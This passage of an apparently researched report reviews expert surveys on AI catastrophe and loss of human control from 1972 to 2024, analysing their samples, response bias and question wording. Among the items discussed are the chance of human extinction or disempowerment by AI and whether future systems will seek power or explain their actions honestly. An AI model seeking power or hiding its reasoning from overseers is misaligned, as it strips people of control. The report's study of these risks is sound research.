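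*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) observes that the 1972 poll came three decades before any other known survey about human-level AI, and that its respondents were not especially optimistic about how soon it would arrive. Of the 62 people who seem to have answered the question on dates, 18 expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 19 chose 50 years and 25 chose more than 50. (These numbers usually appear as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably head counts.) Unless very few people answered the question on takeover, some of those who called the risk substantial must have thought it was decades away. In 2016, two groups of researchers argued over whether anyone can hold both views.

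### Two verdicts from 2008 and 2009

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to human survival, used an informal questionnaire to ask participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks for their best guess of the chance of various disasters before 2100. For the item "Total killed by superintelligent AI", Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* a median of 10 per cent for at least a million deaths, 5 per cent for at least a billion, and 5 per cent for human extinction.

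For most other dangers, the median fell steeply as the death toll rose. For natural pandemics, it fell from 60 per cent for a million deaths to 0.05 per cent for extinction. The median for AI was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that many participants thought an AI able to kill a billion people could kill everyone. Only molecular nanotechnology weapons had as high a median for extinction.

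The respondents had chosen to spend four days at a conference on catastrophe and were not a sample of AI researchers. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many attendees replied. They also left out blank answers, though they acknowledged that some may have meant zero, and counting those as zeros would have lowered the median. They asked readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

Death counts are also an imperfect measure of loss of control. They would exclude the outcome Paul Saffo feared, in which machines keep people as pets, but could include millions killed in a war by generals using an obedient superintelligence.

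Leading AI researchers gave their own view the next year, without numbers. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. The 25 members included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Oren Etzioni, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. They talked by email and phone for several months, and 19 met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. A subgroup on "Pace, Concerns, Control" addressed the fear that people would lose control of intelligent machines.

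Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup wanted to tell the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and to explain why scientists felt comfortable, though some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and research into how likely one was. The subgroup also thought more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.

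Horvitz and Selman published no vote, so nobody outside the panel can tell how many members dissented from the "overall" view. "Low likelihood" also doesn't clearly contradict the Oxford poll, because a 5 per cent chance of extinction is low but still a reason for alarm.

AAAI had asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities" of public anxieties about AI, and the interim report attributes the idea of losing control largely to lay people, novels and films. It doesn't mention that Wiener and Good, who were not lay people, had worried about the same thing. The report also notes that AI scientists found progress somewhat disappointing. Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency" for action and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because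 machine perception was starting to work. If he was right, their comfort in 2009 had depended more on believing that very capable machines were far away than on believing that people could control them. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces that long-running study of the field back to the panel.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at the Future of Humanity Institute, wanted numbers, and between November 2012 and the middle of 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to four groups. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the groups as follows:

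- People who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised. Most were theorists, and many were critical of large claims about progress.
- People at two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines with broad abilities and not just skill at one task. Müller and Bostrom had organised one conference and hosted the other.
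- Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all of them published researchers.
- The 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to a Microsoft database.

Müller and Bostrom received 170 replies to 549 invitations, a response rate of 31 per cent. The number of people who replied is probably a little lower, because anyone who belonged to two groups was counted twice. The response rate ranged from 65 per cent at the AGI conferences to 10 per cent in the Greek association. The conference-goers knew who was asking, and Müller and Bostrom assumed that most people in the other two groups did not.

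Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The AI Impacts surveys later used the same name for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much more demanding. Müller and Bostrom conceded that they should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most people work in.

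They had coined a new term because words like "singularity" would have tied the questionnaire to a particular camp. They partly undermined this neutrality by telling the most-cited authors, in their invitation, that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, subtitled *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

For the fourth question, respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point. They were asked, "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" They divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives each group's average percentage for each outcome.

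| Group | Replies | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
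| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

Adding the probabilities of the two bad outcomes gives the survey's best-known result, a 31 per cent chance of a bad outcome. This is an average of the probabilities respondents gave, not the share of experts who expect a bad outcome, and a few high answers could account for much of it. For example, the 8 per cent that the most-cited authors gave to catastrophe could come from 25 people who said zero and four who said 58 per cent.

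The 31 per cent also depends heavily on who replied. The two conference groups put the chance of bad outcomes at 35 and 36 per cent, while the Greek researchers put it at 19 and the most-cited authors at 21. The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so they weigh heavily in the total. If the people in each group who did not reply thought like those who did, the average across all 549 would have been about 25 per cent for the bad outcomes together, and about 12 instead of 18 for catastrophe alone. Nobody knows whether that assumption is right, but if it is, unequal response rates raised the headline figure by about six percentage points.

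Müller and Bostrom describe the gap as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. This does not quite fit their own account, in which the vast majority of the AGI participants do technical work. Expectations about speed may explain more. Respondents also estimated the chance that machines far better than every human in most professions would follow within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. The median was 90 per cent at the AGI conferences and 50 per cent among the most-cited authors. People who expect machines to surpass them quickly have more reason to expect extreme results, good or bad, and the AGI group did put more than half of its probability on the two extremes. Expectations about speed do not explain the results from the philosophy conference, though, where the median was only 60 per cent and pessimism was just as common.

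Müller and Bostrom did not explicitly ask about control in their questionnaire. A respondent could have put probability on the bad outcomes because of mass unemployment, a dictator who might own the machines, or machines that might escape their makers, and all of these were recorded in the same way. Someone who expected machines to rule people kindly could have called that "extremely good", although people would have lost control completely. The 18 per cent for existential catastrophe is closer to the subject of this report, but Müller and Bostrom did not define that phrase in the questionnaire, and a Greek engineer who had never read Bostrom may not have understood it as he did.

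The paper's summary also describes the question slightly differently from how it was asked. Respondents judged the effect of machines that match a typical worker in most professions, but Müller and Bostrom present the answers under the heading of superintelligence, and their abstract gives a chance of "about one in three" that the move to superintelligence will be bad. Many respondents probably did have superintelligence in mind, since the previous question concerned machines that greatly surpass people.

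Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, declined to take part, writing: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He considered all discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. To check whether the survey had missed others like him, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors and urged them by email to respond. Three did, and their dates gave no sign that non-respondents expected the machines later than the original respondents. Three replies are too few to reliably show such a difference, as Müller and Bostrom more or less acknowledge, and the comparison did not cover the question about outcomes.

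Dreyfus would also have had trouble with the instruction to assume that the machines will exist. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41 per cent of 123 people voting by handset said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. An answer given on that assumption by someone with this view reveals little about what he expects to happen. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4 per cent said that the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach one half, so the assumption probably made little difference to the average.

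Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to make well-founded predictions. The survey was useful for that purpose because it showed that even the most-cited authors who replied put the chance of a bad outcome at one in five, on average. AI safety specialists gave higher figures in later polls, but those respondents were even more strongly selected for their interest in the subject.

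### When a date stood in for a danger

Etzioni, the former AAAI panellist, ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle by 2016 and thought that Bostrom was frightening the public. He dismissed the fear because he thought a machine might be extremely clever without acting on its own account. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as saying that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy".

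Etzioni's argument is serious, but his poll did not test it. In March 2016, AAAI sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, which summarises his article in MIT Technology Review. The question was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?", and it included Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never.

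The article appeared that September under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Etzioni reached this conclusion by grouping respondents who said more than 25 years with those who said never, since he treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat, and that by his logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Russell had taken part in the poll and ticked "more than 25 years", yet he was one of the best-known people warning that superintelligent machines might be catastrophic. Bostrom thought that the median dates in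 his own surveys were too early, so Etzioni's method would also have counted him as an expert who saw no threat.

The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already made this argument. It argued for starting early even if high-level machine intelligence was more than two decades away, because making it safe might take several decades.

In Etzioni's poll, the quarter of fellows who said superintelligence would "never" arrive should logically put the risk from it at zero, though they might still fear less capable machines. The dates the other 60 gave matter to anyone deciding how urgently to act, but the poll doesn't show whether those fellows expected disaster. They may have held any view from Etzioni's to Russell's.

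Dafoe and Russell also overstated their own evidence. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers and that more than half of the respondents saw a "substantial" chance of a bad or extremely bad effect. Only 29 of the 100 had replied, so "more than half" may have been as few as 15 people. Dafoe and Russell themselves set the threshold for "substantial" at 15 per cent, and they counted outcomes that were merely bad on balance, which need not threaten humanity. They were right that Etzioni asked the wrong question, but they didn't establish that most leading researchers thought AI might destroy humanity.

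The dates in the two polls hardly differed. The median respondent among Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors gave 2050 as the year by which high-level machine intelligence had an even chance of existing, with superintelligence to come later. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked and Dafoe was an associate, reported that a more detailed analysis by Dafoe and Russell had found the results similar. The headlines were opposite because Etzioni added something in his article that he had left out of his poll question.

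In November 2016 Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that claims about the risk of AI should rest on data and that his article had offered some. The first AI Impacts survey, also run in 2016, asked a much larger group of researchers separate questions about dates and outcomes, so readers did not have to infer one from the other.

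## Large surveys of published AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The questions have hardly changed, so these surveys can show a shift in opinion, which the Pew and Elon canvassings could not. Since 2022 the organisers have also asked some respondents about a catastrophe caused specifically by people's inability to control AI.

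### How the surveys work

Müller and Bostrom had relied heavily on people who attended their own conferences. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she and her colleagues instead write individually to every author at certain leading venues whose contact details they can find. At first these venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, and sent about 20,000 invitations. Respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the wider list probably doesn't explain the differences between the 2022 and 2023 results.

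The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, because an invitation to discuss human extinction would attract people who worry about it and put off people who find the idea silly. The word "extinction" first appeared on the third page of the survey. The organisers also paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders to encourage busy or indifferent researchers to take part.

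AI Impacts got responses from 17 per cent of the researchers it contacted in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023. Critics have asked whether those who did not respond hold different views. AI Impacts has looked for such a bias and has not found a large one.

No respondent sees the whole questionnaire. The organisers show most questions to a random 5 to 50 per cent of respondents, so that they can cover many topics in about 15 minutes of each person's time. Random assignment also lets them test how wording affects answers. If two random groups see slightly different versions of a question and their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording must be responsible.

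### Four questions about disaster

Two parts of the survey deal with outcomes as bad as extinction. In the first, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will eventually exist. They then divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Müller and Bostrom used nearly the same format.

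In the second part, respondents give a single probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person sees one of three versions:

- The any-cause version asks how likely "future AI advances" are to cause this.
- The inability-to-control version asks how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" is to cause it.
- The 100-year version, which the organisers added in 2023, repeats the any-cause question but limits it to the next 100 years.

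Nearly everyone who finished the 2023 survey therefore answered two questions about disaster: the one with five outcomes and one of these three. Most of the results in the table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Some cells are empty because the paper shows some results on a chart without printing the numbers, and press reports on the 2024 survey leave others out.

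| Question | Year | Number answering | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome of high-level machine intelligence | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| | 2024 | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| Extinction or disempowerment, inability to control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | – |
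| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The 2016 survey included only the question with five outcomes. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives its median for "extremely bad" as also 5 per cent. The other medians were 20 per cent for "extremely good", 25 for "on balance good", 20 for neutral and 10 for "on balance bad". The five medians add up to 80 rather than 100 because each is the middle answer for its own outcome, and the middle answers come from different people.

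Two of the means in the table come from later works that quote the survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the 14.4 per cent for the 100-year version, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 16.2 per cent for the any-cause version. The second work is a study of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the same question, and their median was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the researchers. Much of that gap probably comes from who chose to attend, though the wording and date also differed.

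### When one cause seems likelier than all causes

In 2023 one of the three versions of the extinction question had a median of 10 per cent and the other two had medians of 5. The shares in the last column of the table confirm that the odd one out was the inability-to-control version. A median can be 10 or more only if at least half of the respondents answered 10 or more, and only that version passed the halfway mark. (Grace and colleagues write at one point that 51 per cent gave "greater than" 10 per cent. If that were right, the median would be above 10, so the "at least" in their abstract must be correct.)

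This result cannot be right as a set of probabilities. A disaster caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of disaster caused by AI. Others include a war fought with obedient machines, or a dictator who uses them to disempower everyone else for good. Whatever the true numbers are,

$$P(\text{disaster through inability to control}) \le P(\text{disaster from AI by any cause})$$

The researchers' median was higher for the version of the question that should have had the lower one. No individual has to be inconsistent to produce this result, because nobody answered both versions. But the groups were random samples of the same respondents, so their views should have been about the same before they read the question.

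A small difference in responses produced the gap between the two medians. Of the people who saw the any-cause version, 47 per cent gave an answer of 10 per cent or more, so the median was 5 per cent. For the inability-to-control version the share was 51 per cent, so the median was 10 per cent. This four-point difference doubled the median because few respondents choose a number such as 7 or 8. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, give the higher share as 51.4 per cent, or about 340 of the 661 people. If ten of them had answered 5 per cent instead of 10, the median would have been below 10 per cent.

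If both groups held the same views, chance would produce a gap of four points or more in this direction no more than about one time in 20. The same pattern appeared in 2022, but the groups had only 149 and 162 respondents, so the earlier result adds little evidence.

A more likely explanation is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. A separate group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be broken off. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its scenario required the same break in relations. Mentioning the invasion helped forecasters imagine how the break might happen. Similarly, respondents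 who read "future AI advances" have to think of their own route to disaster, while the phrase "human inability to control" gives them one that most AI researchers have heard of.

Respondents may also have understood the question in different ways. Some may have estimated the chance of disaster assuming that people lose control, without accounting for how likely that loss is, which would give a higher number. Others may have taken "control" so broadly that it covered nearly every disaster. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, one researcher might call it misuse, because the AI did as it was told, while another might say that humanity failed to control AI. The second researcher should give almost equal answers to the two versions of the question, because to her they describe almost the same event. The organisers tested their questions by having people explain aloud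 how they understood them, but they left "control" undefined.

The difference between 5 and 10 per cent should carry very little weight. Researchers asked about the danger from AI in general had a median of 5 per cent, but another random group, half the size, had a median of 10 per cent when asked only about disaster through inability to control AI. Anyone who quotes one figure as the researchers' estimate should remember the other. AI Impacts reasons that if the chance within 100 years is 5 per cent, the chance over all time must be at least that. By the same logic, a 10 per cent chance of disaster through inability to control AI would mean at least a 10 per cent chance from AI in general.

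The share of the danger that comes from losing control also cannot be calculated from the two medians. Dividing one by the other would give 200 per cent, which is impossible for a share. To measure it, the organisers would have to ask each respondent for the overall probability and then ask them to split it among causes.

### A second mismatch

Answers to the question with five outcomes also seem inconsistent with answers to the extinction question, and here the same people answered both. In 2023 the mean probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was 9 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent for the any-cause version of the extinction question. One would expect the first figure to be higher, because "extremely bad" covers extinction and anything else about as terrible, and because respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should make such outcomes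 more likely.

A respondent could consistently give these answers if she thought weaker machines might destroy humanity before high-level machine intelligence arrived, but it seems unlikely that many respondents think this. The question format is a simpler explanation. When people divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, they tend to put something on each, which leaves little for the last one. When they are asked for a single number, they don't have to weigh it against other outcomes. Grace and colleagues consider the answers to all four questions close, and the medians are. But the means differ by a factor of nearly two, so the average a journalist reports depends heavily on which question they choose.

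### How far researchers disagree

In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and 68 per cent thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones. Pessimists tend to quote the first finding and optimists the second. Many respondents count towards both. For example, a researcher who gives 60 per cent to the two good outcomes combined, 20 to neutral, 10 to "on balance bad" and 10 to "extremely bad" is included in both the 38 per cent and the 68 per cent.

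Among respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one. Almost two thirds of all respondents put some probability on both extremes. Most of these researchers do not expect disaster but do not rule it out, and they seem to think very capable machines could bring either great benefit or great harm.

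On the any-cause version of the question, a minority gave estimates high enough to raise the mean to 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median. Most respondents to this version (53 per cent) gave an estimate below 10 per cent. Seniority made little difference to how respondents rated the chance of an extremely bad outcome.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share who gave them at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. Over the same period, their estimate of when high-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of being possible moved 13 years earlier. Expecting the technology sooner evidently did not make researchers as a group expect worse outcomes. Etzioni's 2016 attempt to infer fear from predicted dates therefore looks even weaker.

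### Whether future systems will be honest, explainable or power-seeking

Because a probability of extinction does not show what respondents think will go wrong, the organisers added questions in 2023 about the AI systems themselves. They listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced systems in 2043 would have each one. Between 649 and 667 people answered.

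For ten of the eleven traits, the median answer was an even chance or higher. The exception was "take actions to attain power", which Grace and colleagues call arguably the most sinister trait because a well-known argument for extinction-level danger depends on it. There was no consensus on any trait, as no more than 55 per cent of respondents chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any of them.

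These estimates are for "at least some" systems having a trait, and the implications differ for good and bad traits. One power-seeking system might be enough to cause serious trouble, so a somewhat less than even chance is hardly reassuring. The median respondent gave only a 40 to 60 per cent chance that at least some systems "can be trusted to accurately explain" their actions, and having one such system would be little comfort if the others could not be trusted to do so.

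Researchers were gloomier about the near future. The organisers asked whether users of typical advanced AI systems in 2028 would know the true reasons for a system's choice, meaning that the system would explain its decision correctly and in a way people could follow. Twenty-six per cent called this very unlikely, 35 per cent unlikely, and 20 per cent likely or very likely. This matters for control because, as Wiener warned, an operator has to understand a machine to know when to stop it. AI researchers also study this subject, so their opinion deserves more weight here than on the fate of humanity.

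The organisers also asked about a version of Wiener's other fear, that machines would faithfully pursue a badly stated purpose. Stuart Russell has argued that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". After reading a summary of his argument, 54 per cent of respondents in 2023 said it described a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it was harder than other problems in AI. They rated it more important and more difficult than respondents had in 2016, but they did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems.

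### What worried researchers more

In another 2023 question, respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Two involved machines with the wrong goals. In one, a powerful system whose goals are "not set right" causes a catastrophe, for example by developing and using weapons. In the other, such systems gain great power and people end up with less say in decisions. Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by how many people chose "extreme concern", and these two came seventh and tenth. Every scenario drew substantial or extreme concern from more than 30 per cent of respondents.

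Researchers were most concerned about false information such as deepfakes, with 86 per cent substantially or extremely concerned. 79 per cent said the same about AI systems manipulating public opinion, and 73 per cent about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Researchers were more concerned about this last scenario, which depends on rulers being able to control the AI, than about AI that nobody controls.

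The 30-year limit is probably part of the reason machines with the wrong goals ranked so low, even though half of those asked gave at least a 10 per cent chance to permanent disaster through inability to control AI. The extinction question had no time limit, and in 2023 the researchers' combined forecast was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 24 years. A respondent who expects trouble only some decades after that can call it likely without being very concerned about the next 30 years. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, "concern" also mixes how bad something would be with how likely it is. Deepfakes were already common in 2023, so their likelihood was not in doubt.

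Fifty-five per cent of respondents said that concerns about future risks from AI came to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The organisers did not ask which concerns respondents had in mind, so some may have been thinking of robots in films while having serious worries of their own.

### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The fullest press account is Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from a Hungarian news site. The organisers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 per cent. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. (AI Impacts describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though by its own count the 2023 survey had over a thousand more respondents.)

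On the any-cause version, the median rose from 5 to 10 per cent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent, so it would be misleading to say that researchers had doubled their estimate of extinction. Across the three versions combined, 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. In 2023, between 46 and 47 per cent gave at least 10 per cent, calculated from the figures for each version. That share therefore rose by four or five percentage points, which was enough to move the median. With this many respondents, the rise is probably not due to chance, but it is modest, and the lower response rate is another reason for caution about small changes.

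Neither Portfolio nor SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report with matching figures, gives a separate result for the inability-to-control version. The mean across all three versions was 18.2 per cent, almost the same as for the any-cause version alone, which suggests that the other two also averaged close to 18 per cent. If the 100-year version was again the lowest, the inability-to-control version may again have been higher than the any-cause version, but these figures are not enough to confirm it.

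The two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals drew substantial or extreme concern from 46 and 43 per cent of respondents, compared with 83 per cent for deepfakes and 77 per cent for manipulation of public opinion. Researchers also remained divided about the pace of development. When asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 34 per cent chose slower and 29 per cent chose the current speed. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 per cent.

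These answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, and they come from people who publish at academic venues. Portfolio reports that the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies have been publishing less at the venues on the list. The people who know the most capable systems best may therefore have had little influence on the result.

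### Zhang and colleagues' survey of 2019

Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the first AI Impacts survey, led a similar one in 2019. Her team invited 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 (about 20 per cent) took part. The survey used nearly the same five outcomes. Grace and colleagues report the medians that Zhang's team published in 2022 as 20 per cent for "extremely good", 27 for "on balance good", 16 for neutral, 10 for "on balance bad" and 2 for "extremely bad".

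In Zhang's survey, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 2 per cent, less than half of the 5 per cent that AI Impacts found in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The other four medians were within four points of those from 2016. Researchers may have become less worried for a few years and then more worried again, but a few changed answers could also have moved the median from one round number to the next. Either way, the 5 per cent median is not fixed, and a reader who had only Zhang's survey would describe the typical researcher as less worried.

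Zhang and colleagues also asked about AI safety, which they described as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at "behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". The last of these is close to control in the sense of obedience. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68 per cent of respondents wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, compared with 47 per cent in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Later AI Impacts surveys found 68 per cent in 2022, 70 in 2023 and 72 in 2024. If the questions are comparable, most of the rise had happened by the time of Zhang's 2019 survey, three years before ChatGPT. But the questions may not be comparable, because AI Impacts asked about research aimed mainly at minimising risks, and a researcher who doubts that machines are dangerous could easily support Zhang's broader description.

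## Tests of whether the large surveys can be trusted

In 2023 AI Impacts emailed 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, or 15 per cent. The 85 per cent who did not reply may hold different views.

### The 85 per cent who did not reply

Suppose that half of the people who replied put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent or more. They make up 7.5 per cent of everyone invited. If every silent researcher would have given a lower number, the true share is 7.5 per cent. If every silent researcher would have given 5 per cent or more, it is 92.5 per cent:

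$$0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.075 \qquad\qquad 0.075 + 0.85 = 0.925$$

Without some assumption about the people who stayed silent, the replies show only that the share lies somewhere between these two figures.

Neither extreme is believable. For the true share to be 7.5 per cent, every worried researcher on the list, nearly 1,400 people, must have answered an email from strangers, while only 8 per cent of the others did. A more useful question is how much likelier the worried researchers would have to be to reply before the result changed. If a share $s$ of respondents is worried, and worried people were $k$ times as likely to reply as others, then

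$$\text{true share} = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}$$

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 58 per cent of respondents gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence. The table shows the formula applied to that figure.

| Worried researchers' chance of replying, compared with others' | True share giving 5% or more |
|---|---|
| The same | 58% |
| 1.4 times as high | about 50% |
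| 2 times as high | 41% |
| 3 times as high | 31% |

A fairly small difference in willingness to reply would therefore pull the median below 5 per cent. But even a large difference would leave nearly a third of researchers giving 5 per cent or more, so it is much safer to say that many AI researchers see a real chance of disaster than that most do.

In the comments on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results, readers argued about how much response rates might have differed between worried and unworried researchers. One critic distrusted any survey on such a loaded subject with a 15 per cent response rate, and pointed out that leading medical journals ask for at least 60 per cent. Another commenter thought a threefold difference was implausibly large, because the invitation had mentioned only progress in AI. He noted that the biggest gaps between demographic groups were about 1.5 to one,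 and expected any gap due to worry about AI to be no bigger.

Grace defends the response rate as normal in her methodology FAQ for AI Impacts. One review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 per cent, and about 10 per cent for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the team did a poor job, but a survey with a normal response rate can still give a biased result.

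Grace's evidence about who replied is more useful. The invitation did not mention the questions on extinction, so people could not easily have stayed away because of them. Some might have opened the survey, seen those questions and left, but about 95 per cent of those who answered anything reached the end. Grace also works out a worst case for these losses. If the least worried 5 per cent left early, and the least worried 5 per cent of the rest skipped the extinction question, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile. That answer is 5 per cent, the same as the reported median.

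The team also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61 per cent as likely to reply as the average person invited. The figure was 66 per cent for women, 69 per cent for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84 per cent for people in Asia. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents to Zhang's 2019 survey were likewise more often academics, and had weaker publication records, than people who did not reply.

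These gaps matter only if the missing groups think differently, and mostly they do not. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median answer of 5 per cent on the extinction questions. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median answer of 10 per cent, so a fuller response from Asia would probably have made the results slightly more alarming.

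Another check is to exclude people who worry about AI for a living, which should lower the median if they answered the survey in large numbers. Grace looked only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was still 5 per cent. Only about 10 per cent of all respondents called the subject a particular interest.

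This rules out the possibility that campaigners dominated the responses, but a less obvious bias could remain. Among researchers who have hardly thought about the subject, those who find it silly may be the least willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about the future. Some will have recognised the organisers, whose names and earlier surveys appeared in the emails. In 2024 Grace provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them said they wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, but 12 answers are too few to show how common that motive is.

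The best remedy would be to recruit a random sample of the researchers who did not respond, by some stronger means, and compare their answers with those of the people who did. The critic in the comments suggested inviting about 4,000 people and paying them $100 each. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people had responded, though she still lists much higher payments among the things her team could try. Until someone surveys the people who usually don't respond, the size of the bias will remain a matter of judgement. The evidence suggests that it is small, but even a small bias could move the median.

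### Whether the questions are slanted

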